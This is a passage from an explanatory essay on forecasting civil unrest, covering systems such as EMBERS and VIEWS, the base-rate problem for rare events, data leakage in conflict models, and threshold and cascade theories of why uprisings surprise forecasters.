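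The 68 percent is a share of alerts, not of protests. Muthiah and colleagues say in their other paper that most of the later Brazilian protests were not planned, and that their planned protest model did much better in Venezuela in early 2014. In March 2014 it predicted 69 percent of the protests in Venezuela, and 99 percent of its alerts there were correct. Across all ten countries, it predicted 51 percent of protests, 73 percent of its alerts were correct, and the average lead time was about four days. It predicted almost no protests in Ecuador and El Salvador, which the researchers attribute to less social media use in smaller countries.

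News and blogs contributed more of these alerts than social media did. The planned protest model had a recall of 35 percent using only news and blogs, compared with 15 percent using only Twitter and 3 percent using only Facebook. News and blogs also gave longer notice. Twitter was the most precise source, at 97 percent, perhaps because the model ignored tweets that few people had shared.

For EMBERS as a whole, the researchers removed one kind of source at a time and measured the change:

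| Source removed | Quality | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| News and blogs | −16% | −55% | +35% | −14% |
| Social media | +8% | +30% | +79% | −33% |

Without social media, EMBERS found a third fewer protests, but its alerts came earlier and their precision rose by 79 percent. Social media seems to have supplied many extra alerts, some right and many wrong. Both figures are relative to the full system. Since precision can't exceed 100 percent, the full system's precision in this test was at most 56 percent, well below the 87 percent of month 36. The researchers must have tested a different period or configuration, so these percentages should not be applied to the final results.

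Other research supports the Egyptian study's finding that ordinary talk on social media gives little warning of unrest. In *Study of Manifestation of Civil Unrest on Twitter*, Chinta, Zhang and colleagues looked at riots in Johannesburg and protests over a massacre in Burayu, Ethiopia, and found signs of both on Twitter while they were happening but few beforehand. Explicit announcements can give more warning. EMBERS's alerts became less accurate as lead time grew, but more accurate again at the longest lead times, because organisers had posted the details on Facebook well in advance.

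### What EMBERS missed

EMBERS missed the start of the Brazilian protests in June 2013. As the protests grew, it forecast their spread to other cities and a roughly tenfold rise in their number. By then, people were announcing marches and newspapers were covering them heavily.

In March 2015 about a million Brazilians protested against corruption and demanded the removal of President Dilma Rousseff. EMBERS picked up the start but missed the sudden rise because it failed to recognize many dates in Portuguese. The engineers had recently switched to a new date-reading program that did not support Portuguese, so they had translated its Spanish rules. The translated rules failed on ordinary phrases such as "em catorze dias" (in fourteen days), which an article of 1 February used to say when demonstrators would return. The planned protest model depended on dates, so it missed many announcements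 until language experts helped correct the rules.

Large protests took place across Mexico on 1 December 2014, two months into demonstrations over the disappearance of 43 students. EMBERS had forecast a nationwide event for that day but not the cities involved, so it badly underestimated the number of protests. The organisers had chosen the second anniversary of President Enrique Peña Nieto's inauguration and were using the hashtag #1DMx, short for "1 December, Mexico", which EMBERS did not recognise as a date.

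Both of these later failures involved protests that people had announced, and better software could have prevented them. The failure of June 2013 may be of another kind. Muthiah and colleagues discuss the limits of forecasting with a table that combines their two unknowns, cause and timing:

| | Cause known | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing known** | Planned events | Recurring events |
| **Timing unknown** | Spontaneous events | Black swan events |

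The researchers say most of the largest protests are planned. Recurring events happen on a regular schedule, such as the weekly gatherings of mothers whose children disappeared under the dictatorships in Argentina and Chile. The researchers describe the cause of these events as unknown, which is odd, though a forecaster doesn't need to know it. Their main example of a spontaneous event is Brazil in 2013. They describe black swans, such as the rise of Islamic State, as rare and truly unforeseen, and think it may not be feasible to forecast how they begin.

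The table is a sensible guide to what a daily alert system can do. EMBERS was good at forecasting planned and recurring events and could follow a spontaneous wave once it had started. It would be valuable to a user who mainly needs to know about next week's marches, but it was weakest at warning of new uprisings.

### Newer systems and the forecast that tomorrow will be like today

The Bolivian roadblock system, published in July 2026, predicts whether there will be a roadblock anywhere on six major routes, a much simpler task than that of EMBERS. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti tested it on past data covering 1,762 days from August 2021 to June 2026. For each day's forecast, they trained the model only on data from earlier days. This method, called walk-forward testing, is the best substitute for a live trial.

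They also compared the news-reading system with SARIMA, a standard statistical model that used only the past record of roadblocks. SARIMA ranked days better for next-day forecasts, with an AUC of 0.704 against 0.677. A road that is blocked today is quite likely to be blocked tomorrow, so the past record alone is useful at that range. The news-reading system gave more trustworthy probabilities, especially from three days ahead, but by seven days ahead its Brier score was only about 1 percent better than that of a constant forecast at the base rate. Without the seasonal pattern, the headlines alone gave an AUC of 0.514 for the next day, barely better than guessing.

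At the researchers' preferred cut-off, the system raised an alarm on 63 percent of days and caught 78 percent of next-day roadblocks, with a precision of 51 percent. An alarm every day would have had a precision of 41 percent. The researchers chose the cut-off on the same days they used to measure performance, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. A higher cut-off gave 66 percent precision but caught only 20 percent of roadblocks, which might suit a firm that loses a lot of money whenever it reroutes its lorries. The system made one set of real forecasts, for 12 to 18 June 2026, with probabilities above 70 percent for some days. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti report these probabilities but not how many of the forecasts proved right.

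*Forecasting Civil Unrest in South Africa Using Social Media Data* (2025) uses a hybrid machine-learning approach, though the evidence from Johannesburg gives some reason for caution about using social media for early warning in South Africa. *Uncovering influential factors of civil unrest in South Africa* evaluated four kinds of model on existing data and reports accuracies of 97 and 98 percent. Without a base rate, it is hard to judge forecasting skill from these figures.

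*A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* tests next-day forecasts on the uprising that drove out Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina. This was also a walk-forward test on past data. The researchers used ACLED's records from 1 June to 5 August 2024, the day she fled, to forecast the daily number of protest events nationwide. Their best model was off by about eight events a day on average. Its squared error was about 65 percent lower than that of forecasting the average daily number every day.

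That average is a weak baseline for an uprising in which the number of protests rose steeply. A more natural baseline would predict as many protests tomorrow as today, but the published results do not include that comparison. It is therefore unclear how much the model added beyond the fact that protests were already under way.

Hindsight also helped the model. The share of error it removed rose from 61 to 65 percent when the researchers selected its inputs by hand. One input marked days of major historical significance, which they identified after the uprising had succeeded. ACLED updates its data weekly, so a forecaster in Dhaka in July 2024 could not have used the previous day's figures to predict protests a day ahead.

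The study's analysis of state violence points to a deeper difficulty, which is that the patterns a model learns can change suddenly. Across Bangladesh's eight divisions, deaths on one day had no clear relationship with local protests the next day until the middle of July. On 16 July police shot and killed a student, Abu Sayeed, and the video spread quickly online. From then on, more deaths in a division were followed by more protests there. The researchers chose 16 July as the dividing line with hindsight, because they knew what had happened that day. A model trained on data up to 15 July would have found no clear link between killings and the size of the protests, and would have kept forecasting on that basis just as it stopped being true.

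## Yearly and monthly risk scores for countries, and the problem of rare events

An aid ministry setting next year's budget, or an insurer pricing cover for a factory abroad, needs to know which countries are likely to see serious unrest in the coming months, rather than what will happen on a particular day. Country models produce a risk score, usually the probability that a defined kind of unrest will occur in a given country in a given month or year. These events are bigger and much rarer than the marches forecast in daily alerts for cities. Their rarity makes them harder to forecast correctly and also makes it easy for a weak model to look good.

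### How a country model works

Country models combine slow-changing, or structural, variables with faster-changing ones. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari (2022), in *When the Levee Breaks*, use seven structural variables: population, income per head, inflation, democracy, human rights conditions, ethnic division and religious division. Most of these barely change from one year to the next. A forecaster can use them to see that Egypt is at more risk than Oman, but they are little help in predicting which year unrest will break out.

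To predict timing, the model needs signals that change faster. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari add yearly counts of political events from ICEWS, such as protests and threats, on the theory that large uprisings usually follow a build-up of smaller clashes. They leave out final triggers, such as the Tunisian street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi setting himself on fire in December 2010, because nobody can record such events consistently across countries before they matter.

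A machine-learning method then turns the variables into a score, and the most successful methods use decision trees. A tree sorts past country-years with a series of yes-or-no questions. For example, the first question might be whether the population exceeds 30 million, and the next, for the larger countries only, whether the press reported more than 500 protests last year. If 12 of the 60 past country-years on one branch were followed by an uprising, a new country on that branch scores 20 percent. A single tree gives erratic scores, so a random forest grows hundreds of trees on random samples of the data and averages their scores. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Logistic regression, the older standard method, normally gives each variable the same weight in every country, so it can't easily account for 500 protests meaning one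 thing in France and another in Turkmenistan.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has worked on both signals of unrest and risk scores. *Measuring Social Unrest Using Media Reports* (Barrett, Appendino and colleagues, 2020) presents an index for 130 countries based on articles in major American, British and Canadian news outlets. For each month, the researchers divide the number of articles about unrest in a country by the outlets' average monthly output over the previous year, then rescale the result so that each country averages 100. They count a sharp enough peak as an unrest event. In the six months after an event, the chance of another one rises by about three percentage points in the same country and one point in its neighbours.

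Barrett and colleagues found that past unrest predicted future unrest no better than the country's long-run average rate did. Their definition of an event may partly explain this. A month counts as an event only if the index is higher than in the months before and after it, so two consecutive months can never both be events. This excludes the easiest thing to predict, which is that current unrest will continue into the next month.

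The IMF's forecasting model came a year later, in Redl and Hlatshwayo's *Forecasting Social Unrest* (2021). It applied machine learning to more than 340 economic, social and political indicators to estimate the chance of unrest in the following year. The model had an AUC and a balanced accuracy of about 66 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unrest cases the model predicts and the share of quiet cases it correctly classifies as quiet. A coin toss would score 50 percent, so the model was about a third of the way from guessing to perfect prediction.

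### Why most alarms about rare events are false

A hypothetical model much better than that one catches 80 percent of the months in which unrest begins and raises a false alarm in only 10 percent of quiet months. It could be applied to two sets of 1,000 country-months, one where unrest begins in 1 percent of them and another where the event being forecast occurs in 60 percent.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 60% |
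|---|---:|---:|
| Months with the event | 10 | 600 |
| Hits (80% of these) | 8 | 480 |
| Quiet months | 990 | 400 |
| False alarms (10% of these) | 99 | 40 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 7.5% | 92% |

The model is equally skilful in both columns. In the first there are so many quiet months that even a small error rate among them swamps the hits. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of quiet months with a false alarm, then

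precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

At a 1 percent base rate and with the same recall, the model would have to cut its false alarms from 10 percent of quiet months to about 0.8 percent for half its alarms to be right. This problem does not show up in AUC or balanced accuracy, which are both 0.85 in each column with this single cut-off, because both measures treat event cases and quiet cases separately and ignore how many there are of each.

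An alarm that is right 7.5 percent of the time can still be useful, because the risk after an alarm is seven and a half times the average, while the risk in a month without one is only about 0.2 percent. Acting on such an alarm makes sense if the precaution works and costs less than about a thirteenth of the loss it prevents. An embassy might reasonably respond by updating its list of citizens in the country, but it shouldn't evacuate them.

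The same arithmetic makes two results already mentioned look weaker. Suppose Goldstone and colleagues' model of political instability correctly classified exactly 80 percent of onsets and 80 percent of stable country-years. In their samples, which had three stable country-years for every onset, 57 percent of its alarms would be correct. At the real onset rate of 1.9 percent, only about 7 percent would be. If unrest occurred in one country-year in ten, and the IMF model correctly classified about 66 percent of country-years with unrest and of those without, roughly 18 percent of its alarms would be correct.

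Base rates also explain much of why city-day alerts look so much better than country warnings. EMBERS reached 87 percent precision in forecasting ordinary protests, which are common, under lenient matching rules. A model of national uprisings could be just as good at telling dangerous periods from safe ones, yet nine in ten of its warnings could still be wrong because uprisings are rare. Any comparison of the two precision figures should include their base rates.

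The base rate of conflict deaths can depend heavily on the unit chosen. According to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), 77 countries, or 40 percent, had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, found deaths in only 13 percent of country-months in their historical data. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, divided Africa and the Middle East into cells about 55 kilometres across, and fewer than 0.4 percent of cells had a death in an average month. The three counts cover different years and kinds of violence, but most of the drop comes from using smaller areas and shorter periods.

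### Nonviolent uprisings are harder to forecast than wars

Most country models forecast armed conflict and count a peaceful uprising as "no event", the same as complete calm. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari object that this ignores much of what matters in politics, since nonviolent campaigns achieve their aims more than twice as often as violent ones. They know of only one earlier systematic attempt to predict such campaigns, by Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2017), who built four models from different theories of why people rebel. The best model used political opportunity, the idea that people mobilise when the political system gives them an opening. None of the four predicted well, and the highest AUC on new data was about 0.75.

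Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari set out to forecast armed and unarmed conflict together. Their events come from NAVCO, a database of campaigns that had at least 1,000 participants, lasted at least a week and publicly sought to change the regime or the territory it rules. They trained eight algorithms and five combinations of algorithms on the years 1995 to 2008, then tested them on 2009 to 2012. The best AUC was 0.978 for armed conflict and 0.829 for unarmed conflict. Logistic regression was usually among the weakest methods, and the tree methods beat it by 12 to 26 points on a measure better suited to rare events, the area under the precision-recall curve. (This is roughly the average precision as the forecaster lowers the cut-off until every event is caught. Guessing scores the base rate.)

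The improvement from 0.75 to 0.83 is probably smaller than it looks. Chenoweth and Ulfelder tried to predict the onset of uprisings, while the later model is scored on every year in which a campaign is active, including its second and third. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari also picked their best result from 13 methods after seeing how each did on the test years. Nonviolent campaigns occur in only about 6 percent of country-years, so the test years contained perhaps 30 or 40 positive cases, few enough that luck could have affected which method scored best.

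The researchers predicted armed conflict better than unarmed conflict with every algorithm they tried. They conclude that the problem is probably the variables, which explain civil wars better than peaceful revolts. But wars also last longer, so more of the score for forecasting armed conflict can come from predicting that last year's war will continue.

The Arab Spring gave the model its hardest examination. Using data up to 2010, it produced these probabilities of a mainly unarmed conflict in 2011:

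| Country | Forecast for 2011 | What NAVCO recorded |
|---|---:|---|
| Morocco | 97.5% | Unarmed conflict |
| Egypt | 50.7% | Unarmed conflict |
| Algeria | 7.5% | Armed conflict |
| Tunisia | 0.3% | Unarmed conflict |
| Bahrain | 0.2% | Unarmed conflict |
| Jordan | 0.1% | Unarmed conflict |
| Lebanon | 0.04% | Neither |
| Syria | 0% | Unarmed conflict |
| Libya, Yemen | No score | Armed conflict; both kinds |

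The forecast for Egypt was a success. Its score of 50 percent was far above the base rate of 6 percent, and few people gave such a strong warning in 2010. The forecast failed for Tunisia, where the wave began. Protests there had started in mid-December 2010, so that year's event data included the first two weeks, but two weeks hardly change a yearly count. Libya and Yemen had no scores because some of their data were missing. This is a common problem for country models, since the governments most likely to face a revolt are often the ones that publish the fewest statistics.

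Seven of the scored countries in the region had an unarmed conflict in 2011, including Iran, which scored under 5 percent. An alarm set at 50 percent would have caught two of the seven, Egypt and Morocco, with no false alarms in the region that year.

The model gave Egypt 50.7 percent for 2012 as well. NAVCO records no campaign there that year, so the forecast counts as a false alarm, although large protests against military rule continued. The model's forecasts were worst for Spain, where NAVCO treats the Basque separatist campaign as having turned from mainly violent to mainly nonviolent in 2010. The forecasts did not reflect this change. Errors like these come partly from how an uprising is defined, and a better algorithm would not remove them.

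### Old crises, leaked answers and changing causes

A forecast that a war will continue is usually right but rarely tells readers anything new, yet many published scores mix continuing crises with new ones. For *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025) collected the US State Department's serious travel warnings for about 60 countries from 2012 to 2023. A warning was in force in 30 percent of country-months, but a new one began in only 1.4 percent. Copying the previous month's list every month would have caught about 95 percent of the country-months with a warning, but none of the new warnings.

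Leaving last year's conflict out of the inputs doesn't fully solve this. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari's headline scores come from models that had no input for whether a conflict was already under way. But those models did receive yearly counts of political events, which the researchers concede may sometimes reflect an ongoing conflict. A tree method can detect a war from several hundred reported clashes, which may be part of why the tree methods scored almost as well as the models that were given conflict status directly.

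Soltani and colleagues also tried to forecast only the onset of armed conflict. Their project at the University of Pennsylvania, Machine Learning for Peace, uses a collection of more than 120 million news articles to count 20 kinds of political event each month, including arrests, censorship and purges of officials. They fed a year of these counts, along with economic data and each country's record of conflict, into gradient-boosted trees and forecast three and six months ahead.

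They first tested the model conventionally, on the last six months of 2023, and it scored a perfect AUC of 1. Only one conflict began in those months, in Mali in September, so the score means only that the model ranked Mali in September above every country-month in which no conflict began. Mali had already been fighting insurgents on and off for more than a decade.

Soltani and colleagues then ran a walk-forward test across ten years, which gave them more than 60 onsets. The AUC fell to 0.68 at three months and 0.61 at six, and the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.03 and 0.02, so on average about 97 or 98 of every 100 alarms would have been false. The model's probabilities were also less accurate than a constant forecast. At a base rate of about 1 percent, forecasting 1 percent every month would have given a Brier score of about 0.01, while the model scored 0.07 and 0.03. The model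 ranked countries somewhat better than chance but greatly overestimated the risk.

These results are for the onset of armed conflict, so they don't measure how well anyone can forecast protests. They do suggest that removing ongoing wars and a lucky test period from the evaluation can lower an excellent score.

Some excellent scores have a simpler cause: data leakage, in which a model is given information that a forecaster could not have had. This most often happens when the data are split at random. If a researcher shuffles all the country-years, trains on 80 percent of them and tests on the rest, Syria in 2013 may land in the test set while Syria in 2012 and 2014 are in the training set. The model then only has to fill in a missing year of a war, having been trained on the years before and after it. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari avoided this in their final test by keeping the later years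 separate.

Researchers can also introduce leakage when they clean their data. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined civil war studies in which complex models had appeared to beat logistic regression by a wide margin. In one study, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the filled-in test data contained information about the outcomes the models were supposed to predict. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in these studies, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

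A model can pass a well-designed test and still fail later because the causes of unrest change. Bowlsby and colleagues, whom Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari quote, argue that "the drivers of instability are not constant over time". The mix of events also changes. In the NAVCO data, violent campaigns became slightly less common after 1995 and nonviolent ones more common, so a model trained on the earlier years will overpredict violent campaigns and underpredict nonviolent ones.

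Retraining on recent data helps, but there may not be enough of it. For the travel warnings, Soltani and colleagues tried training on the latest three, four or five years, and five worked best, even though that included older patterns. Similarly, when Mittermaier and colleagues chose between regional and general models based on past performance, using three previous years worked better than using one or two, because a model that did well one year often did badly the next.

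### An AUC of 0.95

In March 2026, *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* reported an AUC of 0.95 for a random forest that gives warnings 6 to 12 months ahead. The data cover 2000 to 2023 and include ACLED's event records, GDELT, economic indicators and measures of democracy. The score is far above the IMF model's 0.66 and above any that Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari achieved for unarmed conflict.

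The first reason to be careful is the high base rate, with 662 instability events in 5,830 country-years, or 11.4 percent. That is six times the rate at which Goldstone and colleagues found instability beginning, which suggests that the definition is much looser or that the count includes crises already under way. If it does include them, much of the 0.95 could come from recognising countries that are always in trouble. The model's main predictors are population, income per head and the quality of government, which all change slowly, and this fits that explanation.

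A model with this AUC could plausibly catch 80 percent of events while raising false alarms in 10 percent of quiet years. That would give 530 hits and 517 false alarms, so about half its alarms would be right, which would be quite useful. At a base rate of 1.9 percent, the same hit and false-alarm rates would mean that about 13 percent of alarms were right.

The event records may also be incomplete. ACLED began in Africa, and as late as 2020 Barrett and colleagues described its coverage outside sub-Saharan Africa as "rather limited". If the instability events come from ACLED, a riot in Peru in 2005 would be missing from the data, and the year would be recorded as quiet. A random forest could then score well by learning which countries ACLED covered, and income per head would be a strong predictor of that coverage.

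The list of countries is also odd, because it has 265 countries and territories while the world has fewer than 200 sovereign states. The World Bank's standard files have a little over 260 rows because they include groupings such as "Arab World" and "Euro area" as well as countries. If those groupings stayed in the data, they would add dozens of "countries" that never have a coup or a riot, and ranking them as safe would raise a model's accuracy score.

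None of this proves that the 0.95 is wrong. Its significance depends on whether the researchers trained the model on earlier years and tested it on later ones, and on how well the model scores when tested only on new crises in countries that ACLED covered throughout. In Soltani and colleagues' work, a different test lowered a perfect score to 0.68, so a similar drop here would not be surprising.

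### The VIEWS challenge

Forecasters can avoid most of these traps by publishing their predictions before the events happen. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, issues monthly conflict forecasts. For its 2023/24 challenge, 13 teams submitted forecasts in June 2024 for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data that ended in April 2024. The outcomes could not leak into the models because they had not happened yet. This makes the challenge the strictest public test of country-level conflict forecasting, though it covers deaths in war and not protests.

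The teams had to forecast the number of deaths in fighting that involved a state, for whole countries and for the small map cells in Africa and the Middle East. Hegre and colleagues asked for a full range of possible outcomes with their probabilities, because a single number leaves out too much. A 1 percent chance of 120 deaths and a 60 percent chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but an aid agency would prepare for them very differently.

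To score such forecasts the organisers used the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of at most *x* deaths, *y* is the actual number, and the bracketed term is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Hegre and colleagues give the example of a forecast with a 90 percent chance of no deaths and a 10 percent chance of 101. If nobody dies, the score is 0.1² × 101, or about 1. If 101 people die, it is 0.9² × 101, or about 82. A second forecast, split evenly between no deaths and 120, scores 30 in either case. Over one month with no deaths and one with 101, the second forecast has the better average, 30 against 41. Over ten months with no deaths and one with 101, the first is much better, with an average of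 about 8 against 30.

The organisers also set up simple rivals that any serious model ought to beat. Their average country-level scores for 2018 to 2023 were:

| Simple forecast | Average CRPS |
|---|---:|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 |
| The latest month's deaths continue | 158.2 |
| Any of the past 12 months may repeat | 49.4 |
| Any month from any country in the past 20 years | 56.2 |

The forecast that repeated the latest month's death toll did worst, mainly because of one year. For 2023, it carried forward the toll from October 2022, when the war in Ethiopia was extremely deadly, through a year in which a peace agreement held. A forecast that used all of the past 12 months as its range of possibilities, which the organisers call "Conflictology", did much better. It uses only the country's own recent record, without theory, economics or news.

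Conflictology, the organisers' own benchmark, proved very hard to beat. In February 2025, part of the way through the forecast year, PRIO reported that it ranked first for both countries and map cells. The next best at the country level were two statistical models, one by Randahl and Vegelius and the other by Brandt. For map cells, Mittermaier and colleagues were among the next best. After the forecast window closed, their models ranked first at that level among all the teams' entries, but that ranking doesn't show whether they beat Conflictology.

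On the earlier test years, Mittermaier and colleagues did beat it and the other simple forecasts, by widely varying margins. Their general model's CRPS was about 10 percent better than the best simple forecast's in 2018, and about 0.3 percent better in 2022. They argue that such small gaps hide real differences in quality, because more than 99 percent of the cells have no deaths and every sensible forecast gets those almost exactly right. When they looked only at countries that had some violence in a year, their models were clearly better. This is a fair defence, but it selects the countries after the fact, which a user of the forecasts can't do.

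Their models were also better at predicting where people would die than when. The forecasts for a cell barely changed from month to month, while the actual number of deaths rose and fell sharply. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, the model put the chance of any deaths below 1 percent before a serious outbreak of violence. Mittermaier and colleagues trace the problem to the inputs. A country's history of conflict is often the only detailed, fast-changing information available, so the models rely on it heavily, but it is little help where there has been no conflict.

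An earlier VIEWS contest had similar results. Its teams had to forecast the change in the number of deaths, and on the usual measures most of their models did worse than a forecast of no change. However, PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* reports that the average of all the models was significantly more accurate than a typical single model.

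The VIEWS challenge counts only deaths in armed conflict between a state and an organised opponent, which leaves out most of the unrest that protest forecasters care about. In September 2025, police in Nepal shot demonstrators during a youth-led uprising that brought down the government within days. Those deaths don't fit the definition, so a VIEWS forecast of zero for Nepal that month could have been exactly right without indicating that the government was about to fall. A fair test of protest scores on that uprising would take the scores published by August 2025 and compare Nepal's with those of countries that stayed calm, because a high score for Nepal would mean little if forty quiet countries had scored just as high.

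## Why large uprisings and viral cascades surprise forecasters

Forecasters have done worst at the start of large uprisings. EMBERS missed the beginning of Brazil's protests in June 2013, and Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari's model gave Tunisia a 0.3 percent chance of an unarmed conflict in 2011. Late or missing data explain part of these failures, but theories dating back to the 1970s suggest that better data would only partly help. People decide whether to join a crowd based on how many others have joined, so the outcome is sensitive to details that nobody records.

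### One person in a hundred

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, assigned each member of a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. Joining gets safer as a riot grows, because the chance of arrest falls. Someone with a job and a reputation to lose will therefore usually wait for a bigger crowd than someone with neither.

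Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 then joins, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter. The riot ends with one person, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

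The rule behind the example is short:

share rioting next = *F*(share rioting now)

Here *F*(*x*) is the proportion of the crowd whose threshold is at or below *x*. In the first square, 2 percent of the crowd have a threshold of 1 percent or less, so the riot grows once 1 percent are rioting. In the second square, only 1 percent have a threshold that low, so the riot stops growing at 1 percent.

Real crowds are unlikely to have such a neat staircase of thresholds, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. He varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread around that average. Up to a standard deviation of about 12.2, the riot stalls at six people or fewer. Just above it, nearly everyone joins. Applying the rule to a crowd on each side of that point gives these numbers of rioters:

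| Round | Standard deviation 12 | Standard deviation 13 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 4 | 45 |
| 12 | 4 | 100 |

A survey that measured only the average threshold would show no difference between these crowds. An observer would also see almost no difference during the first two rounds, but by the fifth round one riot is twice the size of the other and still growing.

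Chance also decides who is in the square. Suppose a city's population has the staircase of thresholds, and random groups of 100 gather in the square. In 37 percent of these gatherings, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nothing happens. In another 14 percent, exactly one person does, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody joins in. Just over half of the gatherings therefore end with one rioter or none, although the city's grievances are the same every time. Two cities with identical populations could have very different histories of rioting, and comparing their unemployment rates would not explain why.

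Few crowds are balanced this finely. Granovetter's team ran simulations in which people paid more attention to their friends than to strangers. The staircase crowd became so unstable that it most often ended with one rioter instead of 100. The crowd with the missing step hardly changed, and rarely produced more than five or ten rioters. A crowd far from its tipping point is easy to forecast, which is one reason "no riot tomorrow" is so often correct in most places.

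### Opinions that people hide

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explains why asking people about their thresholds would fail under a government they fear. He calls the gap between what people want and what they say in public "preference falsification". Each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of pretending. As the opposition appears to grow, opposing the government becomes safer, so more people stop pretending.

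This can make two very different societies look the same. In one of Kuran's examples, nobody openly opposes the government, but if people came to expect that more than half the population would do so, open opposition would climb to 80 percent. In another example nobody openly opposes the government either, but an expectation of just over 20 percent would be enough to bring everyone out. Kuran measures the difference as

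revolutionary potential = (possible shift in support − jump needed to start it) ÷ largest possible shift

The first society scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the second scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A count of street protests would be zero in both.

In this model, growing private anger can make a society easier to tip into revolution, but a revolution starts only when something changes how strong people think the opposition is, or what they gain or lose by joining it. Kuran argues that in France in 1789 and Iran in 1978 the change was largely a loosening of repression. The Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts, apparently to get ahead of American pressure over human rights. A country forecasting model that treated better human rights as a sign of lower risk would have lowered its risk estimate when it should have raised it.

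Revolutions have surprised both outside observers and revolutionaries themselves. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that the revolution would succeed. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland in early 1917, did not expect his generation to see a revolution in Russia. Three days before the Tsar fell, the British ambassador reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious".

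Kuran chose these cases to explain unanticipated revolutions, so they don't show how often revolutions come as a surprise. The theory is also hard to test from the outside, because a calm country may have a high revolutionary potential or none. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the argument to Eastern Europe in 1989 and still predicted that revolutions would keep surprising the world. The claim became the title of Kuran's *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995). The Arab uprisings later fitted the prediction well, and Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* extends it to any place where repression keeps people from speaking openly.

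### Leipzig in the autumn of 1989

East Germany had no mass demonstrations for 36 years after the state crushed a revolt of about 500,000 people in June 1953. On 4 September 1989, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, around 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig, where a small congregation had been meeting on Mondays to pray for peace. In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, Lohmann (1997) counts thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations from 25 September, with a peak of more than 300,000 people on 6 November. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later. Between 4 September and 6 November, the crowd doubled about every eight days on average.

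*Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (Opp, Voss and Gern, 1995) reports that no group organised the huge gathering in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, but by then people knew where to go on a Monday. Anyone could therefore have forecast the day and the place, though nobody knew how many others would come.

*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) explains the growth of the Leipzig marches by what people learned from each one. In Granovetter's model, a larger crowd makes joining more worthwhile, but in an informational cascade it also changes what people believe, because each marcher reveals something that others did not know. The Leipzig marches made public some of what East Germans had privately known about the regime, and the regime could not survive this. People learn most from a crowd when it is larger than they expected. If everyone expects 20,000 and 20,000 come, nobody learns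 much. Lohmann follows 42 Monday marches in five waves up to 1991 and argues that they died away because they had less and less left to reveal.

Lohmann's 1997 article includes a small model in which expectations alone decide whether a revolt succeeds. Ten people live under a government that will fall if at least three of them revolt. Each has a private cost of taking part, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a change of government is worth 1 to everyone. A person joins if the chance of casting the deciding vote, so to speak, is greater than the cost. Three patterns of behaviour are consistent with this rule:

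| What people expect of each other | Chance that any one person joins | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody will join | 0% | 0% |
| Very few will join | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Some will join | 28% | 57% |

The last column follows from the other figures. The population and the risks of protest are the same in every row, so a forecaster with perfect data on grievances and those risks could not tell whether the probability was 0 or 57 percent without also knowing what people expected each other to do.

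*Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) reaches a related result. In its model, a revolutionary vanguard uses violence to change what people believe about the level of anti-government feeling. A revolution is possible under only one of the model's two sets of expectations, and in that case structural conditions influence how many people mobilise. This may help explain why structural variables such as income are more useful for ranking countries by risk than for predicting the year of an uprising.

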